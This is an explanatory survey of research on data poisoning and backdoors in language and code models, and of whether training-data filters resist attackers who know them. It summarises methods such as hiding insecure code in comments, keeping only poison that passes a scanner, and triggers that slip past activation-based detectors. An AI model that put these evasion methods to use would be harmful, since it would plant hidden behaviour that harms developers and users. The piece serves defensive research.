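# Can training data filtering be trusted against an adversary who knows the filter?

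## What a training data filter does and what it means for an attacker to know it

A training data filter is any procedure that removes or rewrites examples before a machine-learning model learns from them. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use most filters to remove junk such as website menus, spam pages and garbled text. Some filters target material planted to change how the model behaves, and others keep out knowledge that the developer considers too dangerous for a model to have. Many filters do well on the bad data their builders collected for testing, but it is much less clear that they still work when the person writing the bad data knows how they operate.

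### Who can write into the training data

A language model learns in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across a large corpus. NIST, the US standards agency, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for one large model in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025). No developer can commission that much writing, so most of it comes from the public web. In instruction tuning, the model then learns from a far smaller set of requests paired with good answers. In preference training, people pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they prefer.

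Outsiders can get data into every stage of training. Anyone with a web page can add text to pretraining data, and people without one can use the comment sections of other pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested text injected into comment sections, and 28.8% of the pages with comments passed the rule-based filters of an open pipeline. NIST notes that some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a listed domain and change what it serves. For instruction tuning and preference training, developers often gather material from large numbers of contributors, any of whom may have their own motives. These datasets are small enough that a single contributor can supply a noticeable share.

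Data poisoning means placing material in a training set so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The effect can be general, such as a more favourable attitude towards some country or company. It can also be a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal the attacker chose, called the trigger. NIST's examples include a phrase that makes a model drop its safety restrictions. A developer who tests such a model without the trigger will notice nothing wrong, which is a good reason to catch the poison before training.

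### What the filters measure

Developers chain filters into a curation pipeline, the fixed sequence of steps that turns a web crawl into a training corpus. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the public pipeline FineWeb filters pages by address, extracts their text, identifies the language, applies several sets of quality rules and removes near-duplicates. DCLM, also public, uses a similar sequence that ends with a learned quality classifier.

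Rules are the oldest part of a filter and take the least compute. They drop documents that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that lack common words such as "the". *propella-1* (2026), which presents a system for labelling documents, cites a finding that standard rules also throw away 18% of high-quality tokens.

Duplicate removal compares documents with one another. The usual algorithm, MinHash, computes a short fingerprint from the overlapping phrases in each document, so near-copies get similar fingerprints. A semantic version turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an embedding), groups similar documents and removes some documents from crowded groups. Both methods hinder an attacker who posts the same text a thousand times, but they are less effective against one who writes a thousand different texts.

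A learned quality classifier is a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble examples of good text. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which presents a family of Portuguese language models, used a large model to grade documents for educational quality and toxicity, then trained lightweight classifiers to reproduce those grades across the whole corpus. A perplexity filter needs no grades. It drops texts with extreme perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text.

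Outlier detection assumes that poisoned examples differ from ordinary ones. The detector places every example in a space of features and removes those that lie far from the rest. A language-model judge is more flexible, since the developer can describe in words what to reject, but *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that running a large model over every document is slow at the scale of pretraining. On smaller datasets a judge is practical, but it does not always help. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge on instruction data containing poison meant to make the model leak private training examples. With the detectors set to flag 2% of examples, the share of poison in the original mixture, most configurations found no poisoned examples. The poison looked like ordinary, on-topic questions and answers.

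That result points to a weakness in all these filters. Developers built rules, duplicate removal, quality classifiers and perplexity scores to catch bad writing, but an attacker's text can be well written.

### What each side knows

An attacker may know nothing about the filter, know its type, be able to run it on their own documents, or know everything about it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of ten years of attacks on machine learning, divides this knowledge into four components: the training data D, the features X that the system measures, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. Perfect knowledge means knowing all four. An attacker who knows only the type of filter has X and f, and can collect similar data, train a substitute filter and write poison that passes it, in the hope that the poison also passes the real filter. An attacker who can run the filter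 can rely on its verdicts without knowing any of the four components.

Biggio and Roli doubt that any attacker has no knowledge at all. Someone attacking a malware detector knows that it detects malware, and therefore roughly what it must measure. The same is true of a filter that selects good English prose. When a developer publishes the pipeline, as with FineWeb, any attacker can download the filter and have full knowledge of it.

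Defenders also differ in what they know. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on poisoned instruction data, distinguishes a "basic" defender, who is looking for poison but does not know the method or the target, from an "oracle" defender, who knows both. In the basic version of the experiment's language-model judge, the model reviews a thousand examples, lists suspicious themes and removes whatever matches them. In the oracle version, the researchers give it the target, the mechanism, the name of the model that wrote the poison and some sample texts, which is more than any real defender has. Researchers use oracle filters as an upper limit on how well a filter of that kind can work. If an oracle filter fails, an ordinary one of the same kind has little chance, but an oracle's success is weak evidence of what a real developer would catch.

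An adaptive adversary is an attacker who knows the filter and writes the poison with it in mind. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires the defender to specify the defence completely before the attacker builds an attack using whatever there is to know about it. The defender's good intentions do not replace this test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences against manipulated inputs, even though the designers of those defences had already tried to attack them adaptively.

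### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case of spam

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out the rule that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained the system, as long as the key stayed secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply this principle to machine learning. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, but they allow the defender a small secret if it can be easily replaced after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. A new random number generated for each use meets both conditions.

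The private weights of a quality classifier are harder to keep secret, because an attacker can learn a little about them from every verdict they can observe. Replacing the filter also does not remove the poison from a model that has already learned from it.

A laboratory with a private pipeline doesn't tell owners when it drops their pages, so an outsider gets very little feedback, and the principle can look too strict for pretraining. Email spam, where this contest began twenty years earlier, gives some idea of how much the lack of feedback protects a filter.

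Statistical spam filters score each word by how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then combine the scores. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) reported that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam even as the first messages designed to get past such filters were appearing, and he asked whether such rates would last. He had reason for optimism because the words that make a message look most innocent are the names of the user's friends and terms from the user's work. A spammer cannot know these words, so each user's private mail worked as a key in Kerckhoffs's sense.

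In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the evidence, including his own experiment. When he padded spam with random words and got no feedback, 0.04% of the messages reached the inbox. He then let the sender learn which messages had arrived, and after 10,000 test messages to one user he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through. Blocking the feedback stopped the attack. He concluded that such attacks are real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

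A year earlier, Lowd and Meek had measured how much feedback from a filter helps a spammer in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and estimated how many innocent words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| What the spammer can do | Naive Bayes: words needed | Maximum entropy: words needed |
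|---|---|---|
| Guess from public text, no test messages | 112 | 149 |
| Send a few thousand test messages | 59 | 20 |
| Send 60,000 to 70,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

With both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. It also held up slightly better against a spammer who could only guess. But it was much weaker than naive Bayes once the spammer could send test messages, because it relied heavily on a few words that testing could find. A developer who chose the filter that was more accurate on past mail would therefore have chosen the one more vulnerable to a spammer who could test messages.

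The only remedy Lowd and Meek found was frequent retraining, which restored both filters to about their old performance against the same word lists. A mail provider can retrain every week, and a missed spam message wastes a few seconds of the user's time, but a language model developer has to wait until the next model to make the correction.

### What a 99% catch rate means

Take a corpus of a billion documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned. Suppose the filter has a catch rate of 99%, meaning that it removes 99% of the poisoned documents, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it also removes 1% of the clean ones. Then:

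- poisoned documents left in: 1,000 × 0.01 = 10
- clean documents thrown out: 999,999,000 × 0.01 ≈ 10 million

The discarded text contains 990 poisoned documents among some ten million clean ones, or about one in 10,000, so nobody will read through it to find out who is attacking. Losing clean text is probably acceptable in pretraining, where developers already discard a lot of text, but it would do more harm in a small dataset of expert answers.

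The 99% figure is the share of poisoned documents the filter caught in a researcher's collection from known attacks, and the next attacker doesn't have to draw from that collection. Suppose the attacker has a copy of the filter and drafts 100,000 documents of the known kind. The filter flags 99,000 of them, so the attacker deletes those and publishes the remaining 1,000. The same filter now catches none of the poisoned documents that reach the web, and the developer still loses ten million clean documents.

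The arithmetic assumes that a document that passes the filter still affects the model as the attacker intended, and much of the disagreement is about this assumption. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for training sets of captioned images, reports evidence for and against it. Against one attack, the filter caught all the poison when the attacker adapted only the wording. When the attacker adapted the images as well, the catch rate fell to 1%, but the attack's success rate with no filter in place also fell, from 87.4% to 8.07%. Against another attack, adaptation cut the catch rate to 12.67%, and the success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. So evading a filter can make an attack almost useless or weaken it only a little, and the original catch rate doesn't predict which will happen.

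### Three things that "trust" can mean

Someone who says they trust a filter may mean only that it has a good average catch rate. That is enough for junk, which does not change in response to the filter. The average catch rate is also easy to measure with a few hundred or a few thousand samples.

Trust can also mean a worst-case guarantee that no attack within stated limits will succeed. Random testing cannot establish this. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, and an attacker does not search at random. A guarantee requires a proof, called a certificate, and certificates exist only for particular training methods. NIST notes that developers adopted many current defences because they appear to work, without proof that they will, and it warns that detecting poison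 in a large training corpus "may be very difficult".

The remaining meaning is that the filter makes an attack take more work. How far that helps depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek judged that 100,000 test messages are worth sending to get ten million spams delivered, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only a thousand accounts. A similar calculation applies to the imaginary corpus. Pretraining experiments have planted a backdoor with about 250 documents, so the ten that slipped through would probably have been too few. To get 250 past a filter that catches 99%, an attacker who can't run the filter must publish 25,000 poisoned documents, which is hard to do unnoticed. An attacker who can run it must still draft 25,000, but can use a language model to write them and publish only the 250 that pass.

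## Outlier removal in classifiers

The spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiment rewrote messages to get past a filter that was already trained. An attacker who can add examples to the training set can change what the filter learns. Researchers studied this attack on small classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, well before people worried about the training data of chatbots. The standard defence against it was outlier removal.

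There was good reason to expect poisoned examples to stand out. A model should learn roughly the same things from examples that look just like clean data as from clean data. To do damage, the attacker has to add something different, and a filter can look for that difference.

### How the filters score an example

A classifier receives each example as a list of numbers, such as how often each word occurs in an email, so every example is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Outlier filters differ in how they score these points.

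The simplest filter removes the points in each class that are farthest from the class average. A variant called the slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two class averages, since this direction separates the classes. A loss filter trains a trial model on all the data and discards the examples it fits worst. A nearest-neighbour filter removes isolated points, for instance those whose fifth-closest neighbour is far away. Another filter uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data, and removes points far from the subspace they span.

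### A limit on what any attack can do

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) tried to bound the damage that any attack could do to a filtered classifier. Their attacker knows the defender's algorithm and all the clean data, and adds a number of poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the number of clean points. The defender applies both the centre-distance and slab filters, then trains a linear classifier by minimising its loss. The loss is zero for an example that the model classifies correctly by a large enough margin, and it grows as the example moves towards the decision boundary and then further onto the wrong side.

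The bound follows from how the defender trains. Take any fixed model θ. The trained model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total cannot be higher than that of θ on the same data. Each poisoned point adds at most the largest loss that θ has anywhere in the region the filter accepts. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is no higher than its total. For every θ, then:

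clean loss of the trained model ≤ clean loss of θ + ε × (largest loss of θ at any point the filter accepts)

An algorithm searches for the θ that minimizes the right-hand side. If some model fits the clean data well and has modest loss on every point the filter accepts, no attack within the poison budget can do much harm. The same search produces a candidate attack, which shows how close the bound is to the damage an attacker can do.

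The result carries over to new data, assuming that the training set is large enough for performance on it to resemble performance on unseen examples, and that the clean points the filter removes have little effect on the model.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested an oracle filter, which is given the true class centres but no information about the attack. They added poison equal to 30% of the clean data to MNIST-1-7, which contains handwritten ones and sevens, and to Dogfish, which contains photographs of dogs and fish. None of their attacks pushed the error above 4%, and their bound guaranteed an error of at most 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish. On IMDB, a set of reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable, just 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

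The results differ because the filter leaves an attacker more room in the IMDB data than in the ones and sevens. The two digits form well-separated groups, so a point that passes the filter cannot lie far on the wrong side. The IMDB data has 89,527 dimensions, one for each word, and many of those words are unrelated to whether a review is favourable. Each irrelevant word enlarges the region the filter accepts without moving the class centres further apart.

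### When the poison moves the filter

No real defender knows the true centres, because computing them requires the clean data that the filter is supposed to produce. The defender has to estimate them from a mixture of clean and poisoned data, so the poison affects the estimate.

Suppose 1,000 clean points on a line have their centre at 0, and the filter keeps everything within 3 units of the centre. Thirty poisoned points at 3 move the centre to about 0.09, so the filter accepts points up to 3.09. Three hundred poisoned points at 3 move the centre to about 0.69. A slab filter measures distance along the line between the two class centres, and poisoned points can also turn that line in a less useful direction.

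When Steinhardt and colleagues replaced the true class centres with estimated ones, 30% poison raised the error on MNIST-1-7 to 40%, far above the 7% limit they had guaranteed for the oracle defence, which uses the true centres. The error on Dogfish reached 22%. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify both datasets as resistant.

Knowing a filter helps an attacker much less if they cannot change it, but the filter still needs a suitable threshold. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analysed filters built from a clean starting set that the attacker knows but cannot corrupt. For some combinations of filter threshold and target model, no amount of poison can produce the model the attacker wants. For other combinations, the attacker can get as close to that model as they like, and the amount of poison needed grows only slowly with the desired precision.

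### Poison designed around the filter

Few attackers control data equal to 30% of a training set. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, allowed the attacker only 3% and let the defender remove 5% of each class, so a perfect filter could have removed all the poison. They developed three attacks and ran all five kinds of filter separately against the same poison. They counted an attack as successful only if it substantially raised the error under every filter.

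| Training set | Examples | Dimensions | Error without poison | Highest error with 3% poison, under the best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little changed |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The nearest-neighbour filter failed because it removes isolated points, and poisoned points that lie close together are not isolated. The loss and SVD filters have a similar weakness. A trial model is more likely to fit a group of similar examples than a single odd one, and the group shifts the main directions of variation towards itself. The centre-distance and slab filters hardly move when the attacker controls only 3% of the data. But an attacker who knows their limits can keep the poisoned points inside them, and on the two text datasets such points could still do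 a lot of damage.

Attacks that ignored the filters did much worse. Koh and colleagues found that none of the existing methods they tested could evade the defences. Even after they added some of their new techniques to the attack from the 2017 work, the loss filter held it to 10.0% error on the Enron data. The version designed with the loss filter in mind reached 23.7%. Anyone who had tested only the older attack would have underestimated the damage by more than half. They would also have misjudged the time an attack needs, since one of the three new attacks took 286 minutes to reach 17% error on Enron and another took 27 seconds.

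Secrecy did help one filter. When the defender used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or trained with a single pass over the data, the loss filter substantially reduced the damage, while the other filters still failed. This protection is fragile because an attacker can easily guess which of two standard loss functions the defender uses.

The experiments also favoured the attacker in some respects. The attacker knew the test set in advance. The poisoned emails were only lists of word counts, which might not correspond to any grammatical sentence, so a human reader could have spotted them. All the classifiers were linear. Even so, Koh and colleagues doubted that a more sophisticated outlier detector would solve the problem. For many ordinary distributions, including the multivariate Gaussian, even a perfect model of the clean data does not stop an attacker from skewing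 the data's averages.

### Looking inside neural networks

A neural network computes its own features from the input, so distances between raw images are a poor guide to how the network processes them. Filters for neural networks usually compare representations, the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. Most of these filters are designed to detect backdoors.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) observes that a poisoned network can give two examples the same label for different reasons. It labels a clean example by the features of its class, and a backdoored example by the trigger together with features of its true class. The defender trains a network on the untrusted data, collects the representations of each class, reduces their dimensions and divides them into two clusters. The method produces two clusters even on clean data, so the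 defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers, such as a single changed pixel, may not separate the clusters well.

The spectral signatures method, also from 2018, scores examples along a single direction instead of clustering them. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which tunes the method for models of program code, describes the procedure. After training on the untrusted data, the defender averages the representations r of all examples with a given label to get r̄, then uses SVD to find the direction v along which the differences r − r̄ vary most. Each example gets the score ((r − r̄) · v)², and the defender removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains. This works when the shared trigger shifts the poisoned examples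 far enough in one direction to account for most of the variation.

In the original experiments, *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) often removed all the poisoned data. Errors on inputs containing the trigger fell to within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The researchers judged that the signature posed "a certain barrier" to anyone designing a backdoor.

Attacks soon overcame this barrier. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on poisoned images whose representations lay close to those of clean images. The test used 100 poisoned images among 800, and the filter was given the poisoned class and allowed to flag more images than the attacker had planted. It found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and about half for the pair where it did best. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) trained networks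 so that clean and triggered inputs had nearly indistinguishable representations. This attack requires control over the training as well as the data.

SPECTRE (2021) tried to strengthen the signature. Clean representations vary more in some directions than in others, and a direction with a lot of natural variation can hide the poison. SPECTRE estimates how much the clean data varies in each direction and rescales the representations to even this out, which should make the poison easier to see. The estimate has to resist the influence of the poison, which is the problem of the shifted centre in many more dimensions. In a constructed example from *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), an ordinary estimate includes the variation caused by the poison, so the rescaling evens that out as well. The filter then picks a direction more or less at random,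 and the share of poison in the remaining data does not fall.

Robust estimation did not make the filter dependable. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tested SPECTRE on small synthetic training sets that stand in for much larger ones. SPECTRE could detect the poison in a set of house-number images, but it could not separate poison from clean data in CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, even though it only had to search the class under attack.

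*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) challenged the assumption these methods share, that clean and poisoned data have separable representations. It confirmed that the assumption holds across a wide range of published attacks, so the filters worked on the attacks that existed when they were tested. It then designed poison to undermine the assumption, using only control over the data, and the defences that relied on separation performed poorly. Outlier filters of this kind also failed on instruction data in the experiment by Draganov and colleagues.

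### Two recent tests

*SteganoBackdoor* (Xue, Zhang and Xie, 2025) tested several filters at once on text. The attacker wanted a classifier to give a chosen label whenever a particular name or phrase appeared, and could add 50 poisoned examples to either 67,349 sentences labelled by sentiment or 13,240 posts labelled offensive or not. The researchers fine-tuned language models of up to 14 billion parameters on the data left after filtering, and compared their poison with examples that simply contained the trigger phrase.

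Without filtering, the plain poison succeeded at least 90% of the time in every test. Filtering cut its success rate to between 0% and about 48%, so the filters were useful against an attacker who ignored them. The new poison still succeeded between about 57% and over 99% of the time after filtering. In four settings where the researchers counted the surviving poison examples, the filters had removed 37 to 47 of the 50 plain ones but only 5 to 14 of the new ones.

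The filters relied on poison reading badly or leaving traces of the trigger in the model's representations, but this poison read fluently and never contained the trigger. Giving the filters access to the model under attack did not help them much. However, the attacker had to know the model's tokenizer, which splits text into fragments, and the backdoor did not carry over to models with a different one. Xue and colleagues also tested only classification, so their success rates do not measure how well such poison would work on a model that writes free text.

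*TraceGuard* assumes that attackers can disguise individual examples, so it looks for patterns that poisoned examples share. Because a small set of poisoned image-caption pairs has to push the model in the same direction repeatedly, the pairs should have something in common, such as a recurring phrase or an odd relationship between similar pictures and their captions. TraceGuard ranks every pair on six measures of such patterns and removes groups that rank high on several of them.

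Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. The next best filter removed 46.9% of the poison and 23.0% of the clean data. For models trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the measure of attack success was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases.

The tests against an attacker with complete knowledge of the filter covered only three of these attacks. In one, disguising the images cut the attack's success from 94% to under 4% when no filter was used, which supports the idea that hiding the pattern weakens the attack. But in the attack where rewording got most of the poison past the filter, the reworded poison was if anything stronger than the original when no filter was used, averaging 34% success compared with 26%. The success rates behind these averages varied a lot between training runs.

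TraceGuard also failed in tests without an adaptive attacker. In one attack, it removed 91% of the poison, but the success rate still rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. Removing every poisoned example in a separate run lowered the success rate to 1.55%. When the researchers resampled a corpus to vary the share of poison, the filter caught none of it at the four levels tested below 5%, although it had caught all the poison from the same attack in the main comparison. It also removed 5% to 10% of the examples in poison-free single-source collections and 20% of those in a poison-free mixed-source collection.

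### How much testing is enough

The tests that went badly, which TraceGuard's designers published, show that anyone who read only the 98.4% average would expect too much of the filter. Three of the 19 tests were adaptive, which is enough to show that the filter can fail but not to establish that it would stop the other 16 attacks if the attackers had the same knowledge.

A believable paper should at least include an attack aimed at the specific assumption the filter relies on. It should report how well the modified attack works without the filter, since the changes may have made the poison harmless. It should also train a model on the filtered data, since an attack can remain fully effective even when the filter catches 91% of the poison. The amount of poison should be realistic, which for pretraining means far below 5%.

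A filter could pass all these tests because the attacker was weak. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose designers had also attacked them, but the designers had little to gain from succeeding. An independent team that is trying to break the filter, with time and access to the code, provides better evidence. If that team failed, it would be reasonable to believe that breaking the filter takes considerable skill and effort.

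Steinhardt and colleagues' bound does not settle whether filtering can be trusted. They meant it for comparing defences at the design stage, because computing it requires a clean dataset. It also does not hold for the training losses of neural networks. Other researchers have since proved guarantees for ensembles of models that vote.

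## Static analysis and code completion models

An outlier filter has no description of what a harmful example does, so it has to infer harm from how unusual an example is. Program code seems to give a filter far more information, because software can parse a program, compare it with catalogues of known security weaknesses, and run it to see what happens.

Code completion models suggest the next line or function as a developer types. Their makers train them on public repositories, many on GitHub, so anyone who publishes code there can try to make a model suggest insecure code to other developers. A filter that removes all insecure code also removes the attacker's examples, without having to identify the attacker. It probably improves the model too, since honest programmers write a lot of insecure code. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on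 Code Completion Models*, collected 4,124 Python files that use a common function for fetching web pages, and 471 of them switched off the check that the server is genuine.

Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, is the usual tool for finding such code. The analyser parses the program into a tree and compares the tree with a set of rules. Some rules match a particular string, others check whether a setting has an unsafe fixed value, and the most elaborate trace data from where it enters the program to where the program uses it. Signature-based scanning, a cruder method, searches the whole file for known text, whether or not that text is part of the working program.

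*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) recommends static analysis as a lightweight first filter for training data. Semgrep, the analyser used in the experiment, matches patterns directly in the source text, so it can handle fragments that would not compile on their own.

### The first attack and the filters it met

*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) assumes an attacker who can add files to repositories that a developer will train on, but who has no access to the training or the finished model and does not need to know the model's exact design. The researchers trained two models on 2,800 popular repositories. One used GPT-2, a language model with over 100 million parameters, and the other used Pythia, a smaller network that Microsoft had put into its code editor.

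The attacker wanted the models to recommend a weak encryption mode, an obsolete version of the protocol for secure connections, or too few rounds of processing for a password. Each aim took at least 800 poisoned files. After poisoning, the GPT-2 model always suggested the weak encryption mode first, which it had never done before. The obsolete protocol rose from 2.2% to 90.5% of its first suggestions, and the weak password setting from 0.6% to 77.4%. The attack was less effective on Pythia, where the obsolete protocol reached 39.5% and the weak encryption mode never came first. Both models remained about as accurate on ordinary code.

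Schuster and colleagues then tried activation clustering and spectral signatures, two filters that check whether a file produces unusual activity inside the model. They gave both filters some of the attacker's own files to learn from. Clustering caught 73% to 100% of the poisoned files but also flagged 34% to 88% of the clean ones. The spectral method did best on one targeted attack, where it caught all the poisoned files and flagged 17.8% of the clean ones. In another test it caught 39% of the poisoned files and flagged more than half of the clean ones. Each poisoned file was mostly ordinary code, and only a single setting in it served the attack.

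Filtering by repository size had a similar problem. A repository containing all 800 of the attacker's files would be larger than 98.5% of the others. But repositories that large supplied about 42% of the lines in the training data, so the developer could not simply drop them.

### Hiding from static analysis

Schuster and colleagues did not try to hide the insecure code. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) ran an existing Semgrep rule over poisoned files of this kind, and it found every one. They then designed two attacks to use against a developer who scans the data before training. The attacker still does not need to know the model's design, but does know in general what scanners read.

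The first new attack, Covert, hid the insecure code in comments and documentation. Static analysers usually skip these because they never run, but a language model still learns from them. A signature search through the whole file would still find Covert's poison. The second attack, TrojanPuzzle, gave the model only partial examples of the insecure code and relied on it to complete the pattern, so a search for the full text would not find it.

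The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen, a family of open code models, on 80,000 files, of which 160 were poisoned. They tested four kinds of weakness. For each unfinished program, they counted an attack as successful if at least one of ten suggestions contained the chosen insecure code.

| Attack | Static analysis of running code | Search for the full insecure text | Success, 350 million parameters | Success, 2.7 billion parameters |
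|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain poison | catches it | catches it | 41.9% | 35.4% |
| Covert | misses it | catches it | 41.3% | 34.6% |
| TrojanPuzzle | misses it | misses it | 20.4% | 18.5% |

Only the Semgrep result for plain poison comes from a test; the other entries about filters are inferred from what the tools read. The unpoisoned model already produced insecure code for two of the four weaknesses, or about 4% of programs overall. Avoiding static analysis therefore barely lowered Covert's success rate, while avoiding signatures as well halved TrojanPuzzle's.

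Stripping comments and documentation before training is a simple defense against both attacks, but the developer then loses text that helps a model connect code with what people ask for. Yan and colleagues pointed out that even if the poison passes the filter, the insecure code appears openly in the model's suggestions, where the user's own scanner can catch it.

### Code that the rules do not describe

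Yan and colleagues designed their attack, CodeBreaker, to survive scans of both the training data and the model's suggestions. Their attacker doesn't know which scanner the developer uses, but can run the common ones and keep only samples that pass. They considered five static analysers and two versions of GPT. They used the same smaller CodeGen model and the same share of poisoned data as Aghakhani and colleagues.

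The main test concerned cross-site scripting, a weakness that lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Each model made 400 suggestions in response to prompts containing the trigger. Models trained on plain poison made 154 to 162 insecure suggestions, depending on how long they were trained, and the scanners caught every one. Models trained on poison that could pass the static analysers made 123 to 178, and those trained on poison that could also pass GPT-4 made 141 to 185. The scanners caught none of these insecure suggestions. Without the trigger, models trained on these two kinds of poison made at most two insecure suggestions in 400, so an ordinary test would be unlikely to reveal the problem.

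A rule covers only the ways of writing a dangerous operation that its author thought of. The scanners checked code against such rules, but the danger lay in what the code did, and a programmer can usually write the same operation in many ways. The model can learn to reproduce the code without understanding the weakness.

Keeping the choice of scanner secret did not help much. The attacker used three analysers to select samples for 15 weaknesses, and the researchers then tested the samples on two others, SonarCloud and CodeQL. SonarCloud missed at least 94% of the samples for every weakness it had a rule for. CodeQL missed between 62% and 100%, depending on the weakness. Samples that got past GPT-4 also got past Llama-3 for 29 of 30 weaknesses, and past Gemini Advanced for 25.

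Making the reviewer stricter can also lead it to flag harmless code. Of 40 harmless snippets that used one of two ordinary Python operations, GPT-4 flagged all 20 that used the first and 13 of the 20 that used the second. Evasion also weakened the attack. Poison written to pass ChatGPT's web version, which was harder to fool, produced only 95 to 118 insecure suggestions.

It is unclear how well these rates hold for larger training sets. When Aghakhani and colleagues doubled the clean data and kept the same 160 poisoned files, success hardly changed for TrojanPuzzle and fell by about six percentage points for the other two attacks. In the same test, two of CodeBreaker's three versions became clearly less effective, while the third held steady. All these models had learned from other code before the poisoned fine-tuning, so the experiments provide little evidence about poison in the original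 pretraining.

### What detectors catch in the data

Near-duplicate removal, a common filter, should have easily caught most of the poison in both experiments, but neither team tested it. Aghakhani and colleagues made their 160 files from ten originals, and CodeBreaker used 20, so most of the files were near-copies. Both teams argued that an attacker could make the copies less alike, which is plausible, and both had duplicated files partly to keep the comparison between attacks fair. Still, the published success rates are for training data that had not been through this filter. An attacker facing it would need more varied material, and neither team measured how much more.

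Static analysis is unreliable even against an attacker who makes no effort to avoid it. Improta built a set of programming requests with secure answers, some of which also had an insecure version that did the same job. The poison used no trigger and was not tuned to any detector. With 60 poisoned examples among 1,200, Semgrep caught 35 and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. An attacker with a copy of Semgrep could run it before publishing and release only the 25 poisoned examples it missed.

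The representation-based filters did worse. At the same level of poison, spectral signatures caught at most 28% of the poisoned examples, and only one in seven of the examples they flagged was poisoned. Activation clustering wrongly flagged between 1% and 61% of a clean dataset, depending on the model and settings. Improta used models of around 220 million parameters and a small dataset, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. But CodeBreaker had reported similar results on its own poison, where clustering caught 85% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged 85% of the clean ones.

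Perplexity filters work better when the poison contains something unusual. *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) trains a simple model on a small amount of clean code to predict each token from the three before it. The detector deletes one token at a time, records how much more predictable the code becomes, and adds up each token's effect across the dataset. It then removes every sample that contains one of the tokens with the highest totals. Across four tasks, it caught 100% of the poisoned samples on average and wrongly removed at most about 10% of the clean ones.

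This took 20 minutes on one dataset, while a detector that used the large model CodeLlama took over 21 hours and wrongly flagged 93% of the clean samples. CodeLlama could use the whole file as context, so it assigned odd tokens a higher probability. The paper considers adaptive attacks, but its 100% catch rate is for existing attacks, which mark poisoned samples with strange names or dead code (code that has no effect on the result). None of the paper's four tasks was code completion.

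The detector in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity* (2025) also targets dead code, but scores whole lines. It reached an AUROC of 0.80, so it ranks a random poisoned sample above a random clean one 80% of the time. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) instead trains a detector on examples of poison. The researchers left one poisoning technique at a time out of the training data and tested the detector on it. This is harder than testing on familiar poison, but no one had designed the omitted techniques to evade this detector.

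Perplexity detectors also need clean code to learn from, and a small amount of contamination can matter. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to repair a poisoned model by removing some of its neurons and retraining it on 10,000 trusted files. After three rounds of training, the TrojanPuzzle attack's success rate on one weakness fell from 55% to 37.5%, but it did not fall when the trusted files included ten poisoned ones.

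### Newer reviewers and scans of the finished model

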